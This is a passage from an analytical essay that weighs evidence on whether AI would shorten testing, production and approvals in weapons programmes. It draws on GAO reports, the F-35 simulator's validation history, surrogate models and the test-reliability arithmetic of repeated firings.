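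The IDA study suggests that approvals matter less than sceptics tend to assume. Van Atta and his co-authors examined six programmes in detail and found that legal protests, revised purchasing strategies and reworked contracts generally delayed them by months rather than years, with the possible exception of a radar programme caught up in a lawsuit. The sample was small and mostly electronics, and all six programmes were still years from initial capability, so later approvals could have delayed them after the study ended.

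### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, spent far more on producing nuclear material than on designing the bombs. The official history *The New World* (Hewlett and Anderson, 1962) puts total spending to the end of 1945 at about $1.9 billion. Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that enriched uranium, accounted for 63% of this, and Hanford, the Washington State site that produced plutonium, accounted for 21%. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, accounted for 4%.

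Los Alamos also built and tested bombs, so design in the narrow sense cost less than 4%. But the production plants also needed a great deal of design, because nobody had built anything like them before, so the 84% that went to Oak Ridge and Hanford paid for design as well as physical work.

The schedule of the uranium bomb closely fits the sceptics' case. Los Alamos had everything except the uranium ready in early May 1945, then waited until late July for the last of the uranium. The United States dropped the bomb on 6 August. Finishing the design a year earlier would almost certainly not have changed that date.

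The plutonium bomb fits less well. In 1944, physicists measured samples of reactor-made plutonium and found that it would not work in the planned design. Los Alamos reorganised around a much harder design, which it tested in July 1945. Hanford had begun delivering plutonium that February, so design and production finished fairly close together. Faster design might have brought the test forward, but only as far as the plutonium supply allowed. But the physicists needed real samples to discover the problem, which is the kind of dependence on physical data that Lavelle describes.

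The project's budget therefore understates how much design affected its dates. The design laboratory received 4% of the money, and although its work had no effect on when one bomb was ready, it may have had a large effect on when the other was.

### Why the other stages might stay slow

Even if design is a small part of the schedule, sceptics still have to explain why AI would not shorten the rest. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, gives the fullest list of possible reasons. Steckler is a research scholar at GovAI, an AI governance research centre, and a former Army aviation officer. His paper is about how the US military adopts autonomous drones, not how engineers use AI to design weapons, but a new missile would meet many of the same obstacles. The table lists his eight barriers with examples from the paper. The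 last column is a rough judgement of how much of each barrier is thinking work, a distinction he does not draw.

| Barrier | Example | Thinking work? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Fitting capable AI into a small drone's weight and power limits | Mostly, though engineers also need field data and better chips |
| Cultural inertia | Army aviators treating drones as helpers for helicopters | Very little |
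| Bureaucratic processes | Two separate offices managing one purchase of drones | Much of it, apart from the authority to decide |
| Political obstacles | Congress repeatedly blocking the retirement of an old drone | Very little |
| Industrial challenges | Dependence on Chinese batteries and rare earth minerals | Some planning |
| Testing and evaluation | An unmanned helicopter that flew within about a year but waited until 2019 for clearance | Test plans and analysis, but not the trials |
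| Integration | Retraining units and keeping drones, aircraft and artillery apart | Manuals and doctrine, but not soldiers' practice |
| Oversight | Commanders approving the use of force | Mission paperwork, but not the decision |

AI could plausibly do most of the work of overcoming only two of these barriers, the technical problems and the bureaucratic processes. Culture and politics are hard to place in either category, since a general may prefer helicopters, or a member of Congress may protect shipyard jobs, despite already having the relevant analysis.

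The Replicator Initiative is Steckler's best evidence for the sceptics, because it involved little design work. In 2023 the Pentagon set out to deliver thousands of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By its deadline in August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds, and most were Switchblades, an existing munition. Two officials from the initiative told Steckler that bureaucracy was a key cause of the shortfall, and he also blames weak manufacturing capacity. Using AI to design drones faster would not have helped much with either problem.

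The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue more generally, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), that progress in AI methods is separate from building useful products and from people adopting them, and that better methods do not remove the speed limits on those later steps. One limit is safety, since people adopt AI slowly where mistakes could do serious harm. Another is how fast organisations can change. Their example is electricity, which brought factories little extra productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners had to redesign whole factories around it. A third is that some knowledge comes only from real-world use. Developers of self-driving cars, for instance, had to test them on real roads and could expand only as fast as their safety record allowed.

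Slow adoption helps the sceptics more than another list of slow stages would, because it also applies to AI in the stages other than design. If test offices and contracting offices adopt AI slowly, their thinking work will stay slow even after a system exists that could do it. Steckler reports a small example from 2024, when the US Navy was fighting the Houthis in Yemen and a warship's captain put off installing an AI-based software update because of doubts about using it in combat.

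But Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis, and war changes how much risk people accept. Steckler expects that a total war against a comparable power would lower most of the barriers he describes, but factories and training would still take time.

### What a small share leaves open

The main weakness of the sceptics' case is that they often treat evidence that design takes a small part of the schedule as evidence that AI would leave testing, production and approvals as they are. The invented 144-month programme has 42 months of thinking work outside design, which AI might also shorten.

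Lavelle assumes that human intelligence is the scarcest input at every step today. If so, abundant intelligence should help at every step, including testing and production. He may still be right that physical capacity would eventually become the limit, but his argument implies a large speed-up before then and gives no reason to expect only a small gain.

AI might help with some current delays more than others. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to ‘struggle’ with key weapons development timelines* (2026), which covers GAO's latest assessment, reports that the Army's second battery of hypersonic missiles is at least six months late because of missing, inconsistent and unclear work standards for making the missiles. This is a production delay, but AI might well have helped someone write better instructions. Contractors also finished a missile-warning satellite in January 2026, four months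 late, and it cannot launch before October because the Space Force's launch schedule is full. More analysis might improve the order of launches, but it would not provide more rockets.

The later stages don't have a fixed length either. SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps as few as 15 employees, won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025 for LUCAS, a cheap attack drone that it had reverse-engineered from the Iranian Shahed. US forces were using it in combat less than a year later. As with the Switchblades, the buyers started with a design or most of one, but here the remaining stages went quickly. The drone is simple and the Pentagon bought it through a special fast route, so the case is weak evidence about submarines or fighter jets. Still, sceptics can't assume that testing, production and approvals will continue to take as long as they do now, even for a weapon that needs almost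 no new design.

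## The case that AI speeds every stage

Supporters of the rejoinder expect advanced AI to shorten the stages after design for ordinary weapons, not only for simple drones like LUCAS. Their argument combines four claims, and each needs its own evidence:

1. Every stage contains thinking work, and AI can do it.
2. Simulation can take the place of many physical trials.
3. Better designs are easier to test and build.
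4. Robots can eventually do the physical work.

The claim about thinking work requires the least from AI. Test officers write plans, contracting officers write tenders, and production engineers write work instructions like the faulty ones that held up the Army's second hypersonic battery. AI systems can already draft such documents. It is less certain that the drafts are good enough for an official to sign, or that drafting took most of the time. If a tender takes a week to write and then waits three months for a signature, a faster draft saves a week at most. The best evidence would be office records of how long people work on each document and how long it sits untouched.

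Simulation could save time on the test range, but only after the model has been checked against real measurements and found accurate enough for the decision it will support. In Xinhua's *How AI is reshaping China's manufacturing landscape*, an engineer at the tyre maker Zhongce Rubber says that virtual durability tests now satisfy carmakers within days, whereas field tests of prototypes often took at least six months. This is the company's own account, and tyre makers can check a model against a long record of real tyres. The designers of a new kind of missile would have no comparable record.

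The claim about better designs is that they save time in testing and production. A design with fewer faults fails fewer tests, and one with fewer parts or more common materials takes less time to make. Testers discovered performance problems in 87 late programmes, which suggests that there is a lot of time to save. But software that optimises only for weight or speed could produce missile shapes that are very hard to machine, so engineers would have to make ease of manufacture one of its goals. Fewer failed tests per programme and fewer hours of work per missile would be evidence for this claim.

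Robots need the most new technology, although they already do some physical work in laboratories. At Peking University, 11 robotic workstations have made 50,000 small solar cells, according to Xinhua's *As AI moves deeper into scientific research, experts weigh its promise, limits* (2026). An AI model proposes the materials and process conditions, the robots build the cells, and the measurements go back into the model for the next round. These robots repeat similar steps on similar objects, whereas a missile plant has to handle explosives, heavy parts and frequent exceptions.

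### Bottlenecks that shift and bottlenecks that disappear

In the weak form of the rejoinder, bottlenecks shift but the total time still falls. In the strong form, bottlenecks largely disappear. The invented 144-month programme shows how much more the strong form requires. The next table adds the four claims one at a time, using moderate guesses. First, AI makes design ten times faster and all other thinking work twice as fast. Second, simulation removes half of the 24 months of physical testing. Third, better designs remove a quarter of the 36 months of physical work in prototype building and production. Fourth, robots halve what is left of those 36 months.

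| Claim added | Months saved | Months left | Speed-up so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does thinking work in every stage | 53.4 | 90.6 | 1.59 |
| Simulation replaces some trials | 12 | 78.6 | 1.83 |
| Better designs are easier to build | 9 | 69.6 | 2.07 |
| Robots do some of the physical work | 13.5 | 56.1 | 2.57 |

Troops would get this weapon in under five years instead of 12. Design time would fall from 36 months to less than four. Testing would be the longest stage, at 18 months, followed by contracts and approvals at 15. The combined share of the programme taken up by those two stages would rise from 42% to 59%, so the sceptics would be right about the remaining bottlenecks but wrong to expect little change in the delivery date.

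About 60% of the saving comes from speeding up thinking work. Someone who rejected the claims about simulation, better designs and robots would still expect the programme to take about 91 months, provided that AI doubled the speed of planning, drafting and checking outside design. Most of the saving from thinking work comes from design itself, which the sceptics already accept that AI can speed up. They would dispute the other 21 months, which come from faster planning, drafting and checking outside design.

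A reasonable test of the strong form is a tenfold speed-up, which leaves 14.4 months for the whole path. Suppose AI does all the thinking work 20 times faster, so that it takes 3.9 months. If waiting for contracts and approvals still takes 6 months, only 4.5 months remain for building, firing and manufacturing. That work takes 60 months without the speed-up, so it would have to go 13 times faster. If lawmakers and officials abolished the waiting, it would have to go only six times faster.

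### Working around the limits

A person can accept the weak form for the near future and something closer to the strong form later. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, takes roughly this view of progress in general in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He lists several limits on the speed of progress besides intelligence, including the speed of the physical world, missing data, human rules and the laws of physics. He expects these to hold back even very capable AI at first. He thinks AI will eventually find ways around many of them, for example by inventing experiments that avoid a slow step, but that some will never go away.

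Amodei writes mostly about biology and medicine, so applying his argument to weapons is an extrapolation. At first, an AI system that had to wait for a test range might only improve the schedule. Later it might help engineers design instruments that collected more data from each firing, so they needed fewer firings. The argument is plausible, but it leaves open how long the first period would last for a missile, which would matter a great deal to a state that expects a war within five years.

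Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, defends a view much closer to the strong form in *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay series. He imagines superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, in the form of billions of automated scientists, engineers and technicians working day and night. He expects them to fit a century of military advances into less than a decade. He also expects robots to automate physical labour and robot factories to multiply rapidly, until the leading state could make millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones.

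This answers Lavelle's argument that physical capacity will be the limit, because a state that can multiply its factories can raise that limit. But multiplying factories takes time too. Aschenbrenner thinks economic growth could reach tens of percent a year. At 30% a year, an economy doubles in about 2.6 years and reaches nearly 14 times its original size after ten. In the first two years it grows by only 69%, so the new designs might arrive well before the factories to make them. A government could expand weapons production faster than the economy grows by taking workers and materials from other industries, as governments have done in major wars.

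Aschenbrenner compares the effect of superintelligence to the 1991 Gulf War, in which the US-led coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. He attributes the result to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. But the coalition led in weapons its units already had and knew how to use, such as guided munitions and better tank sights. Better designs that were still waiting for tests would not have given it that advantage. The comparison therefore supports the strong form only if AI speeds up fielding as much as invention, which is the point in dispute.

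Aschenbrenner also expects industrial mobilisation, and electrical power in particular, to limit the largest AI training centres more than chip supply will, and he complains that American power projects get stuck in reviews and permits for a decade. New missile factories might face similar delays, at least until governments changed the rules. He acknowledges that nobody knows the limits of science or how far "many frictions" could slow things down. He still thinks the military advantage would be decisive, but he doesn't estimate how long testing, production or approvals would take.

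### Two clocks

Researchers at Los Alamos, which still works on US nuclear weapons, are more cautious about whether AI will speed up fielding. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) describe defence planning as relying on two clocks that stay in step. One is the pace at which a state develops its defences, and the other is the pace of science and technology, which determines what its enemies could do. They argue that AI will speed up the science clock and put the two out of step.

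They support this by comparing AI's results with earlier rates of progress:

| Field | Earlier rate of progress | What AI achieved | When the earlier rate would have reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting protein structures | Accuracy on the hardest proteins rose from about 14% in 1994 to 32% in 2016 | Predictions nearly as good as laboratory measurements | The 2070s |
| Simulating the weather | Computing speed doubled every 18 months | A speed-up of 45,000 times | 2045 |
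| Finding stable materials | About 2,500 new compounds a year | Nearly 400,000 new compounds | After about 160 years |

These are large jumps, and the weather result may matter for weapons because engineers design them with similarly complex physics simulations. But all three achievements took place on computers. In the materials example, an AI system only predicted that the compounds would be stable, so they would be near the bottom of GAO's readiness scale.

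Generous and his co-authors also explain why AI could change the economics of research. They imagine six specialists looking for a new way to factor large numbers, which could help a state break codes. If each specialist costs $20,000 a month, a very efficient team might produce one promising idea a year for around a million dollars. AI agents could generate and test a thousand new algorithms in minutes for a few hundred dollars, so using them would make sense even if each algorithm had only a tiny chance of success.

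This argument depends on designs being quick and easy to check. A computer can quickly tell whether an algorithm has factored a number, and the authors think the design of shaped charges, which focus an explosion to pierce armour, is also easy to check. But if each missile design needed a real test flight, testing would still limit the pace of research. The case for faster research is therefore strongest for weapons, or parts of weapons, that engineers can judge on a computer.

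Defence programmes remain slow in this account. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine, which will carry nuclear missiles, formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. Even modest changes to existing warheads typically take a decade. Generous and his co-authors warn that the United States might be unable to adapt its weapons fast enough if AI speeds up an enemy's research. They want much faster responses but don't predict that AI will make them possible. On fielding, their paper supports the sceptics more than it supports the claim that AI speeds every stage.

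Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, describe a more dramatic version of the same mismatch. They wrote the paper at OpenAI, which sells AI systems, and Pruet was also an author of the Los Alamos paper, so the two papers are not independent. They ask readers to imagine that by 2030 AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress at the old pace. Before the last Columbia submarine was first deployed, the science would already be some 50 years beyond the level otherwise expected when that submarine retired. They warn that governments are not prepared for "a century of military science occurring every decade".

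This is a scenario rather than a forecast, and Pruet and his colleagues say they avoid predicting timelines. They think the case that AI will substantially advance science is getting stronger, but they acknowledge that there are "very few measurements" of its impact so far. They also report that experts disagree widely. Microsoft's chief executive hopes to compress 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25, while Narayanan and Kapoor warn that AI could slow science if better predictions from flawed theories led researchers to keep those theories longer.

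The submarine example also depends on fielding, because knowing how to detect a submarine does not endanger it until somebody builds enough sensors, puts them in the right places and gets their data to a weapon in time. If an enemy needed 12 years to do that, the United States would have at least some time to respond, but the new science would be much more dangerous if the enemy needed only one. Both papers explain why slow defence programmes could become a serious problem, but they leave open how much AI would shorten either side's programmes.

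### The Pentagon's seven projects

The US military has begun applying AI to more than weapon design. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the US defence department now calls itself, published a strategy built around seven "pace-setting projects". The table matches each project's stated aim to the stages of fielding a weapon. The last column is a judgement based on those aims.

| Project | Aim | Stage it might shorten |
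|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Have elite units and technology companies discover, test and scale new ways of fighting | Stated need and testing |
| Agent Network | Use AI agents for battle management and decisions | None directly |
| Ender's Foundry | Speed up simulation and link it more closely to development and operations | Design and testing |
| Open Arsenal | Turn technical intelligence into new capabilities faster | Potentially several, from stated need onwards |
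| Project Grant | Make deterrence more dynamic | None directly |
| GenAI.mil | Give personnel across the department access to AI models | Thinking work at any stage |
| Enterprise Agents | Automate administrative work | Contracts and approvals |

Ender's Foundry and Enterprise Agents fit the rejoinder best because they concern simulation and paperwork. Open Arsenal has the broadest aim. According to DefenseMirror's *U.S. War Department Launches Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy*, the strategy seeks to reduce the time between collecting intelligence and using a resulting capability in operations. If that worked, it would shorten nearly the whole route to fielding, though perhaps mainly for software and small changes to existing equipment.

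None of the seven has the stated aim of adding factories, test ranges or robots for physical work. Even the simulation project may do less for testing than its description suggests. DefenseMirror's stated purpose is to anticipate what adversaries can do, and a model good enough for that could still be too inaccurate to replace a missile's flight tests. The strategy shows that officials take the weak form seriously, at least for thinking work, but it gives little support to the strong form.

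The plan also describes intentions more than results. Each project has one accountable leader and must report monthly to the deputy secretary and the chief technology officer, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors. Those reports could show whether a project is meeting its deadlines, but meeting them doesn't necessarily get weapons to troops sooner. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) notes that this was the department's third AI-acceleration strategy in four years, which is a reason to wait for evidence before assuming it will speed anything up.

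In an assessment published six months after the strategy, GAO still expected the average time to initial capability to rise. That isn't evidence that the strategy has failed, because most of the programmes were already years old and six months is a short time in a 12-year programme. An early success would more likely show up in how long one office takes to complete a review, or how many test firings one programme needs, than in GAO's average.

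### A bearing in three minutes

A widely noticed claim about China shows how easily a faster design tool can be reported as faster weapons development. On 27 May 2026 the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, published a report under a headline claiming that AI was "massively increasing" the speed of China's weapons development. The underlying study appeared in *Acta Armamentarii*, a Chinese journal of defence engineering. *AI is massively increasing China's new weapon development speed*, published by a Mexican university's Observatorio Global UDLAP, summarises the research.

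A team from Chongqing University built ChatBearing, an AI system that designs rolling bearings, the parts that let a shaft turn with little friction. It combines language models with engineering calculation tools, simulation and a database of thousands of bearings. The system analyses the requirements, calculates loads, selects a bearing and predicts how long it will last, correcting errors along the way. The researchers tried it on gearboxes for helicopter tail rotors and wind turbines, and on electric vehicle drivetrains. It reduced design time from several hours to under three minutes and lowered the total weight of the bearings.

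The reported saving is in the time needed to design a component, and it doesn't measure how much sooner a helicopter, or any other weapon, reaches a unit. Suppose a new helicopter needed 100 different bearings and an engineer took eight hours to design each one. ChatBearing would save nearly 800 hours, or about 20 weeks of one engineer's work. Without it, five engineers could do the same work in four weeks, probably while colleagues designed other parts. Even if all four weeks were on the critical path, removing them would shorten a 144-month programme by less than 1%.

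Similar tools for thousands of other components could together save much more design time. ChatBearing's predictions of bearing life could also matter more than its speed if they proved accurate enough to replace some endurance tests, and lighter bearings might make a better helicopter. But according to the summary, Chinese weapons developers work on classified networks that are cut off from the public internet and that language models largely cannot enter. Much of the work is still exploratory and outside sensitive programmes. The evidence supports faster bearing design, and possibly better bearings, but not the newspaper's headline.

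### The sceptics' reply

Sceptics can accept nearly all of this evidence, because they already expect AI to speed up science and design. The protein, weather and materials results show faster science, and ChatBearing shows faster design. None of these results shows that a test range will have more free days or that a factory will finish more rocket motors. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and his colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military assimilates it.

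Slow adoption, which Steckler also describes, is an obstacle, but AI could help with assimilation too, for example by preparing training material or finding conflicts between an old rule and a new weapon. The sceptics' reply is therefore strong against treating a scientific result as proof of faster fielding, but weaker against the claim that AI can do thinking work in the later stages.

Faster science could leave new weapons further behind current science. If engineers fix a weapon's technology at the start of a 12-year programme, troops receive 12-year-old technology. If science moved ten times faster, the weapon would arrive the equivalent of 120 years behind at today's pace of progress. Cutting the programme to 56 months, as in the weak-form example, would still leave it about 47 years behind. Engineers could narrow the gap by adding newer technology during the programme, but they would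 have to test those changes too.

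## Whether simulation can replace physical tests

Engineers test a weapon to find its faults, measure its performance, and convince whoever must approve the next step. Simulation helps with each to a different degree.

Simulation finds some kinds of fault much better than others. A simulator that runs a missile's real guidance software can expose a programming error without a launch. It can't expose a badly glued seal or a confusing switch unless somebody thought to include them in the model. DOT&E notes that many problems show up only in a realistic environment or when real users operate the system.

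Measuring performance takes repetition, and the arithmetic is strict. Suppose a missile works with probability R, so that the chance of n successful firings in a row is Rⁿ. Testers who want 90% confidence that R is at least 0.9 need a run of successes so long that a worse missile would manage it less than one time in ten:

0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.1, so n ≥ ln 0.1 / ln 0.9 ≈ 21.9

Showing with 90% confidence that a missile is at least 90% reliable takes 22 firings without a failure. Showing 80% reliability takes 11, and showing 95% takes 45. Even if all 11 of the Precision Strike Missile's flight tests before production had succeeded, they alone would have supported a reliability of only about 81%. Engineers also count tests of components. A faster computer doesn't change the number of firings required. Simulation can reduce it only if somebody agrees to treat the results as evidence, for example by accepting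 a large set of simulated flights in place of 11 of the 22 firings.

The approving official therefore matters. Under US law, a major programme cannot go beyond low-rate production until the head of DOT&E has reported to the defence secretary and Congress on its operational tests. An official can choose to accept the risk of less testing, but simulation replaces a test only when it gives that official as good a basis for approval as the test would.

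### How a surrogate model works

Engineers have used simulations for decades. The newer tool is the surrogate model, an AI model that imitates a slow simulation or a set of measurements. Building one takes five steps:

1. Engineers choose the inputs that matter, such as speed, altitude and the angle of the fins, and decide how far each may vary.
2. They run the slow simulation, or take measurements, at perhaps a few thousand combinations of those inputs.
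3. They train a model, often a neural network, by adjusting it until its predictions closely match those results.
4. They check it on other results that they kept out of the training.
5. They ask it about new combinations, and it answers almost instantly.

A conventional airflow simulation divides the air around a missile into millions of small cells and repeatedly solves equations for each one. A surrogate instead estimates the answer by putting the inputs through a fixed series of multiplications and additions. The AI weather model in the Los Alamos paper works in much the same way.

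A surrogate model's speed per result overstates the time it saves, because generating its training data also takes time. Suppose a simulation takes 10 hours, and engineers run it 2,000 times to train a surrogate that produces a result in a hundredth of a second. Each result then comes 3.6 million times as fast, but the training runs took 20,000 hours of computing. If the engineers need a million results, the whole job takes about 20,003 hours instead of 10 million, so it is about 500 times as fast. If they need only 2,000, the surrogate saves no time, because simulating them directly would also take 20,000 hours.

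Surrogates are least reliable outside the range of their training data. Suppose some force on a missile equals the square of its speed, and an engineer who doesn't know this fits a straight line to data for speeds between 1 and 3. The best line is about 4 times the speed minus 3.67. It is off by at most 0.67 within the training range, but at a speed of 6 it predicts a force of about 20, when the true value is 36. Neural networks are far more flexible than a straight line but have the same weakness, because the training data doesn't determine how they behave outside its range. The check in step 4 won't reveal this weakness if the held-back results come from the same range as the training data.

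Engineers can reduce the gap between a surrogate and the simulation it is trained on by building known physical laws into the surrogate. They can also train several surrogates, treat the answers on which they disagree as unreliable, and run more simulations there. Much of this requires only computing power. The gap between the simulation and the real world is harder to close. If the simulation leaves out an effect that matters in flight, a surrogate trained on it will leave out the same effect, and engineers will need physical measurements to discover the omission.

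### Validation

Validating a simulation means comparing it with real measurements to show that it is accurate enough for the decision it will support. A flight model that is wrong by 50 metres may be accurate enough for choosing between two fuel tanks but not for showing that a missile lands within 5 metres of its target.

In a good validation, engineers use the simulation to predict the result of a real test before it happens, compare the prediction with the measurements, and record the conditions under which the two agreed. A responsible authority then accredits the simulation, which means formally accepting it for a stated purpose. The Pentagon also requires verification, a check that the program does what its developers intended. AI can do much of the verification, because all the material is on a computer, but validation needs physical data.

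A new kind of weapon has the least test data. If a missile has flown 200 times, the designers of an upgraded version can use the measurements from those flights, and might reasonably replace many of the upgrade's flight tests with simulation. A missile with a new engine and shape has no flight data, so its first flights have to supply the evidence that would justify skipping later ones. Simulation should therefore save more tests in an upgrade than in a new design, and more near the end of a programme than at the start. AI-assisted design makes it harder to replace tests if it leads engineers to shapes unlike any that have been tested.

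### Four ways to save time

People who say simulation will speed up testing may mean any of four gains. A hypothetical campaign of 24 test firings, one a month, shows how much these gains differ.

Simulation might let testers conduct fewer test firings. If it replaced eight of the 24, the campaign would be eight months shorter and the range would be free for another weapon during that time. Replacing firings requires the most accurate simulation, because nobody will check the results with a real missile.

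It might also help testers choose better firings. Engineers could simulate 100,000 flights, find the conditions in which the missile comes closest to failing, and test those. The campaign might still take 24 months, but it would be more likely to catch a serious fault, and to catch it early.

Faster analysis could shorten the time between firings. If analysts need a week to study each result before the next launch can go ahead, and AI cuts that to a day, the campaign gets almost five months shorter, provided the range can host each launch earlier. If the range has assigned the programme one fixed date a month, faster analysis doesn't shorten the campaign.

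The fourth gain is finding faults before anyone builds the prototype. In the invented 144-month programme, each failed test added 12 months of rebuilding and retesting, so catching one such fault on a computer would save more time than dropping eight firings. The simulation can also be less reliable for this purpose, because engineers can investigate a warning and dismiss it if it is wrong. The warnings only have to be right often enough to be worth the effort. DOT&E attributes many late programmes to problems that testers discovered, so this is probably where AI can save the most time in the near future, without anyone having to accept a simulation in place of a test.

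### The F-35's simulator

The best-documented attempt to replace flight tests is the simulator for the F-35, a stealth fighter that the United States began to develop in 2001. Operational testers wanted to see groups of F-35s fight large numbers of modern aircraft and air defences. They could not fully do so on open-air ranges, which lacked many of the newest threats. In the simulator, pilots sit in cockpits and fly a model that runs the aircraft's own mission software.

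The F-35 programme's first simulator, VSim, was supposed to replace the hardest and most expensive operational flight tests, according to *Pentagon Tester Warns Against F-35 Block Buy* by POGO, a group that campaigns against waste in government. An early official assessment, *F-35 JSF*, reported a significant risk that the programme would fail to validate VSim. A second simulator, the Joint Simulation Environment, replaced it. Schmidt and Guertin (2026), both former heads of DOT&E, write in *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* that the second simulator's builders began with an incomplete idea of what a credible simulation required and had to abandon the original design and start again.

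In August 2020 the programme office concluded that the simulator did not fully represent the F-35 and barred it from further testing until it was fixed, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2021). By April 2022 the decision on full-rate production was more than ten years late, and GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2022) attributed the delay largely to the simulator. But the simulator can hardly explain the whole delay, because a revision of the whole programme in 2012, after large cost increases, had already moved deliveries back by five or six years.

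Testers finished the open-air part of the F-35's operational tests in June 2021, but at the end of 2022 the remaining work still depended on the simulator. In its *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* for that year, DOT&E considered the planned finish in August 2023 to be at risk, partly because of validation. Officials accredited the simulator "with limitations" on 1 September 2023. It had 65 known deficiencies, which DOT&E judged testers could work around. Testers then flew all 64 simulated trials within the month: 11 of defence against aircraft, 22 of defence against cruise missiles, and 31 of combined attacks on aircraft and ground targets.

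The programme waited 27 months for the simulator, then needed less than one month to run the trials. AI that ran the trials ten times as fast would have saved a few weeks. AI that helped engineers write the simulator's software and find its faults might have saved much of the 27 months, because that work is mostly thinking. But AI could not have supplied the measurements from real flights that the simulation had to match.

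DOT&E reports that the simulator eventually provided the final 42% of the required mission trials. That was 64 trials, which implies about 152 in all and 88 in the open air. This is the closest thing to a documented case of simulation replacing flight tests in a recent weapons programme. But the simulated trials included threats that no open-air range could provide, so they must have saved fewer than 64 flights. Much of the benefit was seeing how the aircraft performed in fights that testers could not otherwise have staged.

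Units received the aircraft despite the long wait. The US services had declared initial capability for their versions between 2015 and 2019. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter*, the 2024 edition, says that factories had been producing at or near the full rate for several years before the formal full-rate decision in March 2024. By May 2023 the programme had delivered over 900 aircraft. The simulator delayed the proof that the F-35 worked, and building aircraft before that proof raised the risk of having to correct faults in finished ones. If a programme had to complete its tests before fielding, the same delay would postpone fielding.

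#### Keeping the simulator up to date

Accreditation applies to a particular version of the aircraft. The next simulated trials are supposed to cover a software release called 30R08, which engineers began fitting into the simulator in August 2024. According to DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, validation was to run through fiscal year 2026, with accreditation early in fiscal year 2027, which began this October. That is more than two years for one release. Squadrons began dedicated operational tests of the same software in real aircraft in September 2025, so in this case simulation is at least a year behind flight testing.

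Other aircraft can share the cost of the simulator, which strengthens the reply. The Air Force has planned a second site in Nevada with up to 12 cockpits for the F-35 and four for the F-22, an older stealth fighter. Both aircraft can use much of the same modelled battlefield, and future programmes may not have to start from scratch as the F-35 did. GAO argued in 2025 that the F-35 programme could deliver its upgrades faster if it made more use of digital models that developers can test in a simulated environment. That would require validation to keep pace with the releases.

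### Nuclear weapons without nuclear tests

The strongest evidence that a weapon can be certified without full tests is the US nuclear stockpile. The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, after more than 1,000 tests. For decades afterwards, the directors of its weapons laboratories assessed the stockpile every year and reported whether it remained safe and reliable without another explosive test.

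They relied on a large programme called stockpile stewardship. Technicians take weapons out of the stockpile and examine them for signs of ageing. Scientists run experiments that reproduce some of the relevant conditions without a nuclear explosion, and they simulate the rest on some of the world's most powerful computers. They check the simulations against both the new experiments and the records of the old tests.

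This shows that officials can accept simulation for decisions with very high stakes. But they accepted it for designs that had already worked in full tests, and the question each year was whether a known weapon had changed enough to matter. The laboratories were simulating weapons close to ones they had tested, which is like using a surrogate model near its training data. A design with no tested ancestor would be much harder to simulate accurately, and success with the old weapons is little evidence of how well the same simulations would do.

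The programme also did not show that simulation is quick or eliminates physical work. The laboratories spent years and many billions of dollars on computers and experimental facilities, and they kept experimenting. Stewardship replaced a kind of test that the government had chosen to give up for political as well as technical reasons, and it was never meant to field new weapons sooner.

### How many programmes use these tools

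Most US weapons programmes have few of the digital tools that would let them replace physical tests. For its July 2026 assessment, GAO asked 48 programmes which of these tools they were using or planning to use. GAO counts a model as a full digital twin only if real-time data from the actual system keep it up to date. A digital thread is a connected record of a weapon's design, test and manufacturing data.

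| Tool or test | Programmes using or planning it |
|---|---|
| Digital twin of the whole system | 4 of 48 |
| Partial twin, without real-time data | 4 of 48 |
| Digital thread that meets GAO's standard | 7 of 48 |
| Test of a fully digital prototype in a digital environment | 4 of 48 |
| Test of a physical prototype in real operating conditions | At least 30 of 41 |
| Physical prototype test linked to such a twin or thread | 5 of 41 |

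The last two rows leave out seven programmes because the question did not apply to them. Six would have had to test in space, and the seventh is mostly software.

Even the four programmes with a full digital twin were still working out how to carry out their plans. One is the MQ-25, a drone that will refuel Navy aircraft. Its manufacturers update its model every three months, and the programme plans to automate the updates by connecting the model to Navy databases. Another is the Navy's next attack submarine, whose planners intend to use digital twins to rely less on physical prototypes and shorten development. GAO's counts don't show how many physical tests any programme has avoided.

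The reasons for the low numbers matter to the argument about AI. An Army air-defence programme that has not yet decided whether to use a digital twin told GAO that it would have to pay for tools, data systems and skilled staff at the outset, from a tight budget. Building and validating the model and connecting it to older equipment would also take significant time. The programme expected data problems too, because contractors may own the data it needs or hold it in incompatible formats. Staff on a new nuclear cruise missile said that they had to work on classified systems with no connection to other networks, so someone has to move data between them by hand.

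AI could reduce some of this work, for instance by writing software to connect two databases. It would help less when a contractor refuses to share its measurements. A programme that keeps poor test records will also have trouble training a surrogate, however good the AI is.

The numbers should rise, because the Pentagon requires programmes that began after 21 December 2023 to use digital engineering unless an official grants an exception. Most current programmes are older than that. The Army is taking a newer approach with its XM30 infantry fighting vehicle. Programme officials plan to link the Army's digital systems to those that hold the vehicle's digital twin, so that all the data from physical tests reach the twin before a later round of testing. This will take effort during the first tests but could help in the later ones. For now, the sceptics are right that physical prototypes dominate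 testing. But the low counts don't show that simulation fails where programmes use it well, because so few have tried.

### Hypersonic weapons and the limits of test sites

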